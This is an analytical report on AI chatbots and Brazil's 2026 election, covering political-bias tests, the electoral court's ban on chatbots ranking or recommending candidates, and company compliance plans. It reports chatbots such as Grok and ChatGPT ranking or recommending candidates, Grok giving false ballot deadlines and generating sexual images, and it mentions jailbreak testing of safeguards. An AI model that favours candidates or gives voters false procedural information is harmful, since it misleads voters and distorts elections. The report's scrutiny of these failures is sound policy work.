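OpenAI's October 2025 test of political bias used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, from an emotionally charged left-wing question through a neutral one to a charged right-wing question. An AI model graded ChatGPT's answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, voicing a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. It also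 estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in everyday use showed signs of political bias.

The 0.01% figure is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code, so the share of political answers that are slanted would be higher. At Brazil's 140 million messages a day, 0.01% would be 14,000 slanted replies daily, and during a campaign they would go to people asking about politics.

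Anthropic's test, from November 2025, compared answers to pairs of prompts from opposing political sides. One prompt might ask for the case for the Democrats' health policy, and the other for the case for the Republicans' policy. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and had a Claude model judge whether the two answers in each pair showed equal depth and effort. The model separately recorded refusals and whether each answer acknowledged opposing views.

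Two Claude models scored 95% and 94% for even-handedness, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%, KnowTechie reported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had just presented as its least biased model, scored 89%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% and 96% for newer Claude models. Anthropic has published the prompts and method, so outsiders can repeat the test or dispute it.

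Bernard questions why both companies count refusals against a model, and suspects they were influenced by a mostly right-wing complaint about censorship. His objection is reasonable for refusals that apply equally to both sides, since these make a chatbot less useful but don't favour anyone. But a chatbot that writes an essay for one party and refuses to write one for the other is biased, and a grader can only detect that bias by counting refusals.

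### Why a good bias score says little about election answers

A chatbot can treat both parties equally and still give false answers. If Claude gives Republicans and Democrats in Arizona the same outdated deadline for fixing a ballot signature, it is even-handed, but some voters from both parties will lose their votes. Neither company's test was designed to detect such errors. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok made many factual errors in the Forum AI study that Bloomberg reported, although earlier versions of Gemini, Claude and Grok had scored at least 94% for even-handedness.

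The tests can also miss favouritism between candidates. Both companies built their prompts largely around opposing views on political issues, so a model can score well without anyone checking how it presents half a dozen candidates for president of Brazil. Grok scored highly on Anthropic's test but ordered the candidates every time in ITS Rio's test. Voters may assume the first candidate listed is the strongest, even if the chatbot gives each one the same number of words.

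Omissions are even harder for a grader to spot. If ChatGPT fairly describes four of the nine candidates for governor, the grader will rate the answer as balanced unless it has the official list. OpenAI does mark down one-sided coverage, but its grader can only compare the sides it has information about. The company also excluded web search from its October test because retrieval and the choice of sources involve separate systems. Those systems matter a great deal for questions about a current election, since a search that returns mostly one party's coverage can tilt a neutral model's answer.

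To test for this, a company would have to use complete, real ballots and ask the same question many times. It could then count which candidates appear, in what order and with how much detail, and compare the answers with the official list. If one candidate usually came first, as Lula did in Brazil, the company would have to find out why.

### The limits of voluntary rules

A company can change its own rules at any time, and voters may not notice. Google's election page still mentioned a "double check" feature for Gemini in June 2026, although Bernard thought the company had dropped it. Perplexity opened an election information hub in November 2024, with data from the Associated Press and Democracy Works, but it was no longer active by June 2026. Changes to OpenAI's rules are easier to track because it publishes its Model Spec in dated versions that anyone can compare. But the company can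 retrain a model or edit its hidden instructions without changing the Spec.

The rules may also cover only some of the ways people can access a model. Anthropic adds its political neutrality instructions to every conversation on Claude.ai and shows the banners there, but a product that another developer builds on Claude may have neither. OpenAI likewise treats its developer interface as outside the main scope of its Brazilian plan. It also disclaims responsibility for content that other companies' apps display inside ChatGPT, expressly including candidate rankings and voting recommendations. A voter could easily mistake such a ranking for ChatGPT's own.

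Public criticism can sometimes push a company to act. X changed Grok in 2024 after US election officials complained that it gave false information about ballot deadlines. But when the rules are voluntary, nobody outside the company can require it to correct an error or punish it for not doing so.

OpenAI's systems look for people who try to generate mass campaign messages or discourage voting, and staff can review the cases. The company can then warn those users, restrict their access or close their accounts. If ChatGPT itself breaks the Model Spec by leaning towards a candidate, a voter can report the answer, but OpenAI itself decides whether anything was wrong with it.

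## What does Brazil's electoral court forbid chatbots to say?

Since March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court has barred companies that offer AI systems from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a user asks. The ban is a short provision in the court's long set of rules on campaign advertising. Some of its wording is so broad that companies can't tell which answers are allowed, and the court set no penalty for breaking it.

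### Why a court writes the rules

Brazil has had electoral courts since 1932. Many Brazilians believed that elections under the Old Republic, which ended in 1930, had been fraudulent, and reformers didn't trust a legislature with a direct interest in the results. They had judges organise elections as well as settle disputes about them, the election lawyer Fernando Neisser explains in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* (2026).

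Statutes give the TSE its power to write rules. The Elections Law of 1997 requires it to issue, by 5 March of each election year, all the instructions needed to carry out the law. According to Neisser, Congress gave the court broader authority over digital technology in 2009 because technology often moves faster than legislation. A justice quoted in the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026) likewise said that the court could respond to AI faster than Congress could.

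Neisser told Courthouse News that the court may work out practical details where a law is too general, but can't use a resolution to create an offence or a punishment that Congress hasn't provided for. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor at Rio de Janeiro State University, thinks it is reasonable for the court to spell out existing law. But she calls AI in campaigns "largely uncharted territory", because there is no clear legislation on it.

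### What the 2024 rules left out

The court keeps its rules on campaign advertising in a resolution from 2019, which it amends for later elections. For the 2024 municipal elections, the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) dealt with AI mainly as a campaign tool. A campaign that used AI to make or alter images or sound had to say so and name the technology. It didn't have to label logos, improvements to picture quality or the usual montage of a candidate beside a supporter.

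The court also banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person depicted gave permission. It defined deepfakes as synthetic audio or video that creates or changes the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. A candidate who breaks this rule can lose the right to run or, if elected, the seat.

The only chatbots the 2024 rules mentioned were those that campaigns use to communicate with voters. A party could run a chatbot to explain its programme if it disclosed the use of AI and didn't present the chatbot as the candidate or another real person.

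The rules also required technology companies to limit the spread of plainly false claims that could damage the electoral process. If companies recommended content to users, they had to leave out candidates' official channels, except for lawful paid promotion. This rule came closest to the later chatbot ban, because it also aimed to stop software from favouring a candidate. The United States has since criticised the rule, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Atacada pelos EUA, regra do TSE evita privilégio de candidatos por algoritmos* (2026).

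None of these rules covered Ana asking a general-purpose chatbot whom to vote for. Even the rule on recommendations applied only to candidates' own channels and posts, whereas a chatbot writes its own text about the candidates.

### How the court adopted the ban

In January 2026, Justice Cármen Lúcia, then the TSE's president, warned that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the October vote, according to AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (The Star, 2026). She had already put the court's vice-president, Justice Nunes Marques, in charge of revising the election rules. The court held a public hearing on the draft advertising rules on 4 February and took written suggestions online, receiving 326 contributions in all. Several civil society organisations asked the court to impose specific duties on AI companies.

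Nunes Marques presented the final text on 2 March. In his speech, which the court published with the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), he spent one sentence on the chatbot ban, saying it would prevent algorithms from interfering in how voters decide. He also praised campaigning in the "real world" because algorithms can't affect it. The seven justices approved the text unanimously. The published record has no discussion of how a company should apply the ban.

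The court's ban on posting AI-altered content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it got more attention at first than its chatbot ban. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) began with the ban on altered content and described the rules as applying to candidates and parties, but the chatbot ban applies to companies. The chatbot ban came after ITS Rio's first round of tests, so Grok and Perplexity weren't breaking it when they ranked the candidates that March.

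### The ban, clause by clause

The ban is in article 28, paragraph 1-C, of the court's advertising rules. It applies to "application providers" that offer AI systems. In Brazilian law, an application provider is a company that offers an internet service, so the ban binds OpenAI but not Ana. In *Propaganda Política*, a 2026 guide from the regional electoral court in Bahia, Barreiros Neto asks whether voters may request voting suggestions from AI tools, and answers by reproducing the paragraph. The paragraph implies that voters may ask for suggestions, but the company may not provide them.

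The opening words may also cover more than chatbots. In 2024, the court defined AI as a system built on logic, knowledge representation or machine learning that can produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. Many search engines and social media feeds fit that definition. If a search engine places one party's website above another's, someone could argue that it has ranked the parties. Nunes Marques spoke only of AI systems that recommend candidates, which suggests that he had chatbots in mind, but the court didn't limit the paragraph to them.

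The ban applies "even if requested by the user". A company therefore can't defend a recommendation by saying that the voter asked for it or that the chatbot only applied the voter's own criteria. OpenAI's promise to keep "the user in control" is hard to reconcile with the ban when a user wants the chatbot to recommend a candidate.

Item I forbids companies to "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a ban on ranking or prioritising information about candidates. The court didn't use the word "information", and adding it changes the meaning. A chatbot that gives one candidate three paragraphs and another a single line has clearly prioritised information, but it is less certain that it has prioritised a candidate.

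Item II forbids companies to issue opinions, indicate an electoral preference or recommend a vote. It also forbids any direct or indirect political or electoral "favouring or disfavouring", and expressly includes automated responses. A violation doesn't require proof that the company intended to help a candidate or that the answer changed a vote. A chatbot that calls one candidate's crime plan unrealistic may have disfavoured that candidate. Because the rule is about electoral advertising, "issue opinions" can only sensibly mean opinions about the election, although read literally it would also cover a chatbot's opinion of a film.

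Items III and IV forbid companies to let their systems create sexual or nude images of candidates, or write electoral advertising that amounts to political violence against women. Boselli and colleagues connect the ban on sexual images to a scandal in early 2026, when Grok produced thousands of images of undressed women and children.

Paragraph 1-C does not address accuracy. If a chatbot wrongly tells Ana that she can move her registration in June, the answer is harmful even though it doesn't rank or favour anyone. Other articles cover the circulation of plainly false claims that could damage the electoral process, but they would not easily apply to one wrong deadline in a private chat.

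The court also set no start or end date for the ban, which took effect on publication. It is unclear whether item I applies before the campaign, because it mentions "candidates" and in April Brazil had only would-be candidates. Elsewhere in the same rules, the court names would-be candidates separately when it wants to include them. A company could therefore argue that item I didn't cover a governor who was only thinking of running. That argument would be harder to make about item II, since a chatbot can recommend a vote before anyone has registered. AFP treated rankings that chatbots produced in April as defying the rule.

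### Five answers to one question

Suppose Ana comes back in September, after the parties have registered their candidates, and asks, "Who is the best candidate?" The table shows how the ban applies to five possible answers.

| Answer | Does it break the ban? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal, with a link to the official list | No | Nobody gains an advantage |
| All the candidates in alphabetical order | No | The order has nothing to do with merit |
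| The candidates in order of their poll results | Unclear | Whether "rank" includes repeating a pollster's ranking |
| A comparison of the candidates' policies | Unclear | Whether "prioritise" includes choosing what to mention and at what length |
| One candidate named as the best | Yes | The chatbot has recommended a candidate |

A chatbot can safely refuse to answer voters' questions because the court didn't require it to answer them. But a company could still get into trouble if its chatbot refused to discuss one candidate's record and discussed a rival's, since that might disfavour one of them.

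The alphabetical list should be safe too. Every list puts somebody first, so if any order counted as a ranking, a chatbot couldn't name the candidates at all, which the court is very unlikely to have wanted. But the list has to be complete, because leaving out minor candidates helps the others. The company should also decide beforehand which names to sort by, since Ronaldo Caiado comes before Lula if he is listed as Caiado but after him if he is listed as Ronaldo.

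A chatbot that names a favourite candidate breaks both items. When AFP asked about the best candidates, ChatGPT listed "the 'technically' best options today" and named two politicians. Recommending two politicians instead of one doesn't make the answer lawful, and neither does qualifying it with "technically" or "best for you".

The list in poll order is harder to judge. In its favour, the chatbot is reporting a fact, poll respondents produced the order, and newspapers publish such lists throughout a campaign. But Ana asked who was best, and a list headed by the front-runner looks like an answer to that question. The same list would be much easier to defend if she had asked who was ahead. ITS Rio counted poll-based lists as orderings in its March test, but judges don't have to follow the researchers' definition.

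The rule could also be read to allow or forbid a comparison of policies. If the chatbot describes every candidate's crime plan under the same headings, at similar length and without a verdict, it hasn't ranked anyone in the ordinary sense, but its choice of headings can still favour someone. Headings about police numbers will suit a candidate who promises more police, and headings about the causes of crime will suit somebody else. If "indirect" favouring includes this effect, almost any useful comparison risks breaking the rule. The risk grows if Ana first says what matters to her, because the chatbot will then leave out whatever she doesn't care about.

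"Rank" and "prioritise" can reasonably be read narrowly. They appear beside "recommend" and "suggest", so they probably refer to the same kind of conduct, which is steering a voter towards a choice. That reading also fits the reason Nunes Marques gave. But the court used four verbs where one might have been enough, and a judge may assume that each adds something. The narrow reading is persuasive for policy comparisons, since the broad one would leave voters with little more than candidates' names. It is less persuasive for a list of candidates in poll order, because such a list is clearly a ranking.

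The court has given little help in interpreting its rules, which define mass messaging, microtargeting and synthetic content, but not "rank" or "prioritise". During the consultation, someone proposed telling judges to interpret the penalty provisions restrictively. The TSE's table of suggestions records that Nunes Marques didn't accept this, but it was part of a longer proposal on disinformation, so his refusal doesn't show that he wanted a broad reading. In August, the court and the Attorney General's office announced a guide to AI for parties, candidates, public bodies and platforms, according to O Dia's *Tribunal Eleitoral e AGU vão lançar guia para uso de IA* (2026). The AI rules as a whole were still causing difficulty days before the vote. *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026) reported on a project that had found novel interpretations of the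 rules and problems in applying them.

### A prohibition without a penalty

The court set no penalty for breaking paragraph 1-C. A candidate can lose their seat over a deepfake, but that penalty can't apply to a chatbot company. A campaign chatbot that breaks the disclosure rule has to go offline, but the court didn't extend that measure to general-purpose chatbots. Nunes Marques told his colleagues that the new rules were not a package designed to threaten and punish.

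Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could order a daily fine. The Star reports that the amounts are not set in advance and that companies could challenge them. The 2026 resolution mentions daily fines only for breaches of article 15, a separate provision. To impose one for a breach of paragraph 1-C, a judge would presumably have to rely on the general power to enforce court orders.

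A daily fine applies only if a company disobeys an order, so the company pays nothing for the original answer. Suppose a party complains that Gemini named a rival as the best candidate. A judge could order Google to prevent such answers and set a fine for each day it fails to do so. Google would pay only if Gemini kept recommending candidates after the deadline. Because a model's answers are partly random, the party could probably find another bad answer, and Google could produce many good ones. The judge would then have to decide how many bad answers amount to disobedience.

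The usual order in Brazilian election cases is to remove a post, which is hard to apply to chatbots. As Barreiros Neto explains, a removal order is void unless it gives the content's web address or an equivalent identifier, and an answer in a voter's private chat normally has no public address. A judge would have to order a change to the product instead. A lawyer at ITS Rio told Courthouse News that complying could require structural changes to AI systems, because companies can't easily make a separate version of a model for an election. That may overstate the difficulty, since a company can also add instructions or a filter for users in one country. Google restricted Gemini's election answers in 2024 without building a new model for each country that voted.

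If Neisser is right that the court can't create a penalty by resolution, it couldn't have added a fine to paragraph 1-C. A company might go further and argue that the ban itself creates a new unlawful act. The court could reply that Congress told it to keep the rules on online campaigning up to date, and that equal treatment of candidates is an old principle of election law. Neisser described the limit in general and didn't say that the chatbot ban exceeded it.

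### Do the rules on proof and joint liability reach chatbots?

Article 9-I, new in 2026, lets a judge reverse the burden of proof in some cases about AI-generated content, but not for breaches of the chatbot ban. The judge may do so if the complainant would find it excessively hard to prove digital manipulation. The other side must then show how it used AI and that the information is true. The court limited article 9-I to breaches of articles 9-B, 9-C, 9-D and 9-E, and the chatbot ban is in article 28.

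Article 9-I was designed for doctored videos and would be of little use in a chatbot case, because nobody disputes that AI wrote ChatGPT's answer. The complaining party has to prove what the chatbot told voters and how often, and the company holds the records of its answers.

It is less clear whether article 9-E covers a chatbot's recommendation. The article makes companies jointly liable, in civil and administrative law, if they do not immediately take down certain content during the election period. In 2024, its section on AI covered only content without the proper label. In 2026, the court widened it to include the dissemination or sharing of synthetic content that breaks any prohibition in the resolution. Paragraph 1-C is one of those prohibitions, and the court's definition of synthetic content includes text. Based on the wording alone, article 9-E could therefore cover a chatbot's recommendation.

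The rest of the article supports the opposite reading. A company that answers one person in private has hardly disseminated anything, and by the time anyone complains there may be nothing to take down. Joint liability also normally means that a company shares liability with someone else, such as the user who posted a video, but here the company's own system produced the text. The TSE's table lists another rejected suggestion, which would have applied article 9-E to companies whose services generate forbidden deepfakes. It records Nunes Marques's decision but not his reasons. He may have thought the existing wording was enough, or he may not have wanted to hold the makers of AI tools liable in this way.

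Article 9-E therefore probably doesn't reach Ana's private chat. Grok's replies on X, however, are public posts that others can read and share and that X can delete. AFP found users there asking Grok which would-be candidate they should vote for. If Grok's reply recommends a candidate, a judge could plausibly apply article 9-E, and article 9-I might then apply too, because its list includes article 9-E. The same would be true if Ana posted a screenshot of her chat, though the network hosting it might then be liable instead of the chatbot company.

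### What civil society groups made of the rule

Boselli, Nóbrega and their co-authors work for three Brazilian organisations: ARTIGO 19, which defends freedom of expression; Aláfia Lab, a research group; and IRIS, an institute that studies the internet and society. All three had asked for specific duties for AI companies. In its *Contribuicoes a Resolucao do TSE sobre propaganda eleitoral* (2026), IRIS also urged the court to balance the obligations it placed on internet companies.

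Boselli and colleagues call paragraph 1-C very welcome. They cite a 2025 Aláfia Lab survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians, and 13.3% of those aged 25 to 34, said they used chatbots as a source of information. They worry that private answers escape public scrutiny, and that chatbots will repeat falsehoods that other AI systems wrote. These are good reasons to regulate chatbots, but paragraph 1-C addresses only part of the problem, because it doesn't ban false answers that favour nobody. When discussing the paragraph, they don't ask what "rank" covers or how the court would punish a breach.

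They have doubts about the provisions around it. They fear that campaigns will use article 9-I against genuine videos, since someone who filmed a rally on a phone may be unable to prove that no AI was used. They also find article 9-E unclear about when a company has to act. "Immediately" could mean immediately after publication, after the company learns of the content, after a complaint or after a court order, and they want the TSE to specify which.

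They welcome the requirement that companies file compliance plans, which must cover article 28 among others, but point out that the court didn't clearly require anyone to publish them. They also read the rule as making a plan a condition for selling paid promotion of electoral content. On that reading, a chatbot company that refuses political advertising wouldn't have to file a plan. OpenAI refuses such advertising but filed a plan anyway.

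## How does Brazil's court supervise the companies?

The TSE supervises chatbot companies mainly by making them explain in writing how they will follow the election rules. In March 2026, along with the chatbot ban, it adopted article 125-B, which requires internet companies to draw up a compliance plan. In July, the court's president issued Order 463 (Portaria 463), which sets out who must file a plan, the deadline and the required contents. The president can question a company, reject its plan and order an audit. But most of the evidence on whether the safeguards work is confidential, and a company that sells no political advertising loses little if it doesn't file.

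### Who had to file

Article 125-B requires a company to list, for each election rule, its measures, the indicators it will use to track them, and the deadlines and results it expects. X Brasil (2026), the Brazilian subsidiary of the social network X, quotes the article in full in its compliance plan. The court decides what companies must achieve and lets them choose how, an approach lawyers call co-regulation. IDP, a university in Brasília, published a report on co-regulation, *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais* (2026), the month before the court adopted the article.

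Justice Nunes Marques, who had drafted the March rules as the court's vice-president and was now its president, signed Order 463 on 27 July. The TSE (2026) published it on 30 July and gave companies 17 days to write their plans, until 16 August, the day official campaigning began. By that deadline, the chatbot ban had been in force for more than five months. The court then had seven weeks to study the plans before the first round.

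The order settled two doubts that Boselli and colleagues had raised about article 125-B. Companies must publish part of their plans, and they must file them even if they refuse political advertising. A company must file if people can use its service to generate synthetic content with AI. Synthetic content includes text, so the rule covers chatbots that only write.

The duty applies to companies with more than five million monthly active users in Brazil, counting every service in the same corporate group, so Meta AI is counted together with WhatsApp and Instagram. The court can ask a smaller company for a simplified plan if its service could significantly affect the election. The court has exempted e-mail, closed video meetings, non-profit encyclopaedias and services that mainly carry edited or licensed material, such as news. Small and exempt companies still have to obey the election rules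 themselves.

The electoral courts' website has plans from OpenAI, Google and X Brasil. It is unclear whether Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Perplexity and DeepSeek also filed. Meta is far above the threshold for filing, and Microsoft very probably is too, since it also owns LinkedIn. Whether the other three had to file depends on how many Brazilians use their chatbots each month. Under the order, the court will name on its website any company that had to file and didn't.

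### What stays confidential

Each company files a single plan with a public layer and a restricted layer. In the public layer, the company explains what each measure is, how it works in plain terms and which rule it serves. The restricted layer holds test methods, classification criteria, logs and detailed data, and only designated court staff may read it.

The TSE limited this secrecy. A company can't classify a whole measure as restricted, and it must publish an overall indicator for each one. Under the order, this indicator must measure how far the company achieved the expected result over a given period, not just describe a process.

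In exceptional cases a company may also withhold information from the court itself. It has to give a reason, such as a trade secret, a foreign law or a technical inability to put the information into words. If the court's president accepts the reason, the company faces no consequence. If he rejects it, the court publicly records the refusal as partial non-compliance.

Article 15 of the order, which covers chatbots, has a stricter rule for tests. Companies must tell the court whether and how often they test their safeguards, before and during the election period. The specific results stay only in the restricted layer, and companies don't have to include them in their final reports.

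There is good reason to keep some of this material confidential, since a list of the prompts that got past a safeguard would help others get past it. A success rate reveals much less. If Google disclosed that Gemini had recommended a candidate in 3 of 1,000 test conversations, voters and rival candidates would learn something useful without anyone learning how to reproduce the result. Because the order refers to "specific" results, a company could still publish an overall rate, and the general rule on indicators arguably requires one.

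### What the court asks about chatbots

Under article 15, a company with a chatbot has to describe five things:

- the safeguards that stop it from favouring candidates or parties, or recommending a vote
- the safeguards against sexual images of candidates and against electoral advertising that amounts to political violence against women
- its defences against users who try to get round these safeguards
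- its labels for synthetic content
- its schedule of tests

The ban covers ranking and prioritising candidates, but in the first item of the order the court asks only about opinions, comments, favourable content and voting recommendations. The item cites the ban's paragraph, so rankings are within its scope. Still, a company could answer the question as written without explaining what its chatbot does when Ana asks for the candidates in order of their poll results. The court hadn't defined "rank", and a direct question would at least have made each company say what it took the word to mean.

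Article 15 has no item on accuracy either, so a company can answer all five items without saying how often its chatbot gives the right registration deadline.

Under the order's general requirements, a company must give a deadline and an expected result for each measure, and it can't simply repeat its legal duty as the result. The order rejects generic commitments and statements of intent, and a company's own word isn't enough to prove compliance.

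### How OpenAI, Google and X answered

The three public plans differ in how directly they deal with the ban and in what they let outsiders check.

| Company | What it says will prevent favouritism | What it tells the public about results | Limits it states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Training, usage rules, refusals, automated detection and human review | A political bias test of GPT-5; the evidence for each neutrality measure is restricted | Third-party apps and the developer interface are outside the main scope |
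| Google (Gemini) | Instructions to the model, filters, further training and human review | Gains in general safety evaluations of Gemini 3 | Gemini may repeat partisan views from its training data |
| X (Grok) | Classifiers and refusals that reduce the risk of recommendations | No target or result in the section on Grok | X Brasil says it can't control how Grok works |

OpenAI says it relies on several layers of safeguards rather than a single election filter. This should avoid the overblocking that Google's filter caused in 2024, but it also makes OpenAI harder to supervise, because the court's staff have no single component to check.

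Many of OpenAI's layers are sensible precautions against people who misuse ChatGPT, but they don't address what it tells an ordinary voter like Ana. OpenAI's example of a request that ChatGPT should refuse or redirect is a request for messages urging a group of voters to support a candidate. The company's monitoring staff look for fake official documents, impersonation of candidates and unusual patterns of questions about voting procedure. OpenAI promises "adequate treatment" of requests to rank candidates or recommend a vote, and its safeguards may produce a refusal or a more neutral reply, depending on the context. The company doesn't say which of these Ana would get, or whether a neutral reply could still rank the candidates.

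The plan includes a table of OpenAI's measures, with a column for monitoring and evidence of results. OpenAI has blacked out that column for all nine measures on political neutrality. The expected results are public but hard to measure. For example, the expected result of OpenAI's rules on the model's behaviour is that ChatGPT operates under principles designed to avoid a political agenda of its own. This describes OpenAI's intention and can't be used to judge whether the measure succeeded.

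This seems to fall short of the order, which says that an overall indicator must always be public. OpenAI's possible defence is that when a measure depends on data from the campaign, a company may promise to monitor it and supply the figures later. But the company still has to say how it will collect the data, how often and by what general criteria. If OpenAI gave these details for the nine measures, it gave them in the restricted layer.

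OpenAI's published result on political neutrality is its 2025 bias test of GPT-5. Elsewhere in the plan, the company says it tested a newer model, GPT-5.6, with automated attempts to break through its safeguards. These attempts used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, but the plan doesn't give their success rate. The test also concerns people who use tricks to get a forbidden answer, while a voter who wants a recommendation will usually just ask for one.

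OpenAI's plan covers custom versions of ChatGPT but excludes the developer interface. If a start-up used that interface to build a voting guide with 200,000 users, OpenAI's plan wouldn't cover the guide, and the start-up would be too small to have to file its own. The ban would still apply to the guide, but nobody would have to tell the court how the guide would comply unless the court asked.

ChatGPT's search feature raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI says that its safety measures apply to search, but that article 15 may apply differently to pages ChatGPT retrieves and text it generates. If ChatGPT finds a website's ranking of the candidates and repeats it, OpenAI could argue that the website did the ranking. This argument is weak if ChatGPT has rewritten the list as its own answer to who is best, but stronger if it only shows a link.

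Google filed one plan for YouTube, Google Search and Gemini. It arranged the plan under five headings of its own, such as content policies and advertising, while OpenAI and X followed the order's articles more closely. The court's staff therefore have to work out which duty each of Google's measures addresses.

In the part on Gemini, Google describes general methods: standing instructions that steer the model away from certain answers, filters that can block prohibited material, and human reviewers who check samples of conversations. Google also reports that Gemini 3 is less likely than earlier versions to agree with users' factual errors. That helps with factual questions, but a model that reliably corrects false statements can still tell a left-leaning voter to choose the left-wing candidate.

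Google concedes that it is hard to make Gemini follow its guidelines every time, because people can ask almost anything and the model's answers vary. The Star reported that in April, after AFP had tested the chatbots, Google said that Gemini responds to users' prompts and that its answers don't necessarily reflect the company's views. Although that is surely true, it isn't a defence under the ban.

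### The plan for Grok

X Brasil filed the plan for Grok but says it has no technical or legal means to intervene in how Grok works. SpaceXAI, the American company that develops the chatbot, has that power. X Brasil promises to cooperate with SpaceXAI and with the companies that operate X. If the court wanted Grok to answer differently, X Brasil would therefore have to pass the request on to SpaceXAI.

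X Brasil's plan addresses the ban directly. It says that classifiers and refusals reduce the risk that Grok will recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, express a preference or tell someone how to vote. This is closer to the court's wording than OpenAI's promise of adequate treatment. But X Brasil says that SpaceXAI "is implementing" these safeguards, so some were apparently still unfinished in August. X Brasil expected all the election controls in its plan to be fully working by polling day, 4 October, but many voters would have asked their questions before then.

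X Brasil sets numerical targets for political advertising, which X doesn't allow in Brazil. It expects no more than 50 prohibited political advertisements to get through during the election, and aims to catch at least 80% of them before a user complains. X Brasil's section on Grok has no such target. The company could have set one, for example by promising that Grok would recommend a candidate in no more than a stated share of test conversations.

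The order also requires companies to assess the risks their services pose to the election. X Brasil lists twelve risks, including deepfakes, fake accounts and errors by moderators, but not the risk that Grok might recommend a candidate. Its controls against misleading information on when, where and how to vote include a button that asks Grok to explain a post. Grok gave false answers about US ballot deadlines in 2024, so the company should at least have considered that the button might add to the misleading information.

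Outsiders can check one of X's election safeguards. To comply with the rule against recommending candidates' accounts, X built a filter that removes those accounts from the "For You" feed unless the user already follows them. It published the code, so anyone can read the criterion. A language model is harder to inspect, but SpaceXAI could publish the instructions it gives Grok about Brazilian candidates, or a set of test questions with the results.

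X had a poor record on this kind of openness before the plan. Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says* describes a July 2026 assessment that scored platforms on how accessible their policies were, whether people could report problems, and how open they were about the Brazilian elections. Grok and Telegram averaged zero, while Meta and YouTube had the highest averages, at 0.8. X Brasil's August plan has since made some information about Grok's safeguards public.

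### What a company loses by not filing

A company that misses the deadline first gets a notice and five working days to file. After that, until the company files, the court names it on the court's website and can demand the missing information directly. During that time, the company also can't obtain the accreditation and registration that article 125-B ties to a compliance plan.

The third consequence matters most to companies that sell paid promotion of electoral content. OpenAI and X don't sell it in Brazil, so they would lose nothing they use. If a company files on time but the court's president later declares its plan inadequate, he must revoke its accreditation and registration. That also wouldn't penalize a chatbot company that doesn't need them.

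The second consequence, which the court calls "direct regulatory supervision", is milder than it sounds. The court may ask for the information that the company should have put in its plan, and the company gets at least ten working days to reply. Suppose the court had notified a company on Monday 17 August and sent its questions on 25 August, after the five days were over. The answers would have been due around 9 September. With the extension for technically complex requests, they would have been due around 16 September, less than three weeks before the first round. If the company sent nothing, the court would record the failure and could ask again.

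The order is also unclear about when this supervision ends. Under one paragraph, it stops when the court receives the late plan, but under the next, it continues until the court finishes analysing the plan.

Companies that refuse political advertising have one practical reason to file a compliance plan. If the court finds that a paid electoral advertisement ran on a company's service, the company can become subject to the rules for sellers of political advertising, even if its own terms prohibit such advertisements. It can avoid this by showing in its plan that it had already taken steps to keep such advertisements out. This probably helps explain why X Brasil devotes so much space to advertising it doesn't sell. The incentive is unrelated to how a chatbot answers voters.

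Bad publicity may have more effect. OpenAI and Google probably don't want to appear on an official list of companies that ignored Brazil's electoral court, particularly during a campaign. DeepSeek, which is based in China, may care less. The order sets no fines, but it states that breaches may lead to court action by those entitled to complain under the Elections Law, which means parties, coalitions and candidates, but not Ana.

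### Audits and complaints

The president of the court can order a technical audit, including on his own initiative. The order calls this audit "independent" in one place but says in another that the court will conduct it. The auditors may look only at what the president's decision covers and can't see information from other companies. They could still learn things that outside researchers can't, such as what instructions Gemini receives about Brazilian candidates or how often OpenAI's own tests produced a recommendation.

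The court's staff could check what voters see without an audit. They could open accounts on each chatbot, ask the same questions, as ITS Rio did in March, and compare the answers with the plans. If a company had promised that its chatbot would not recommend candidates and the chatbot did, the court's president could demand changes to the plan. The company would have at least ten working days to respond, which would work in August but is too slow for a problem that appears in the last week of a campaign.

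The order gives only limited help to a candidate who has to prove what a chatbot told voters. It lets courts use the answers a company gives under direct supervision as evidence in proceedings about the election rules, but it has no similar provision for the restricted layer of a plan that a company filed on time. A judge might still be able to obtain that material, though the order gives clearer access to the records of companies that didn't file a plan than of those that did.

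Candidates can also complain to the companies. OpenAI asks parties to use its web form for reporting content and verifies them against the contact details in the court's registers. It can't do the same for most candidates, because the court made their e-mail addresses and telephone numbers confidential in 2026. OpenAI treats a candidate who writes from a party's e-mail address the same way as the party, and any other candidate as an ordinary user. Access to OpenAI's response times for all these groups is restricted. X Brasil has a dedicated e-mail address for candidates and parties.

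A court order is a more reliable route for a time-sensitive complaint because a judge sets the deadline. OpenAI asks the electoral courts to create an account on Kodex, an online system for government requests, and submit their orders there. It says it will respond within the period the court sets and act within the technical limits of the service.

A file at MPF, Brazil's federal prosecution service, includes ITS Rio's second round of chatbot tests. The file's number dates from 2025, before the ban existed, and including the tests doesn't by itself show that prosecutors are investigating a chatbot company.

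### Voluntary agreements

The court also works with companies through voluntary agreements. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported that on 16 July, Nunes Marques met representatives of Meta, X, Telegram, TikTok's owner ByteDance, Kwai, LinkedIn and Google. The companies signed memoranda and joined the court's permanent programme against disinformation. Under the memoranda, the court and the companies will work together to spread official information about the election, using measures that depend on each company's business.

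Three of these companies have widely used chatbots, but OpenAI was not at the meeting. The agreements focus on disinformation that could undermine the election, an aim that suits social networks better than chatbots. Under its memorandum, X receives alerts from the court about harmful posts, sometimes through an electronic system, but such alerts are little use for a chatbot's recommendation in a private chat.

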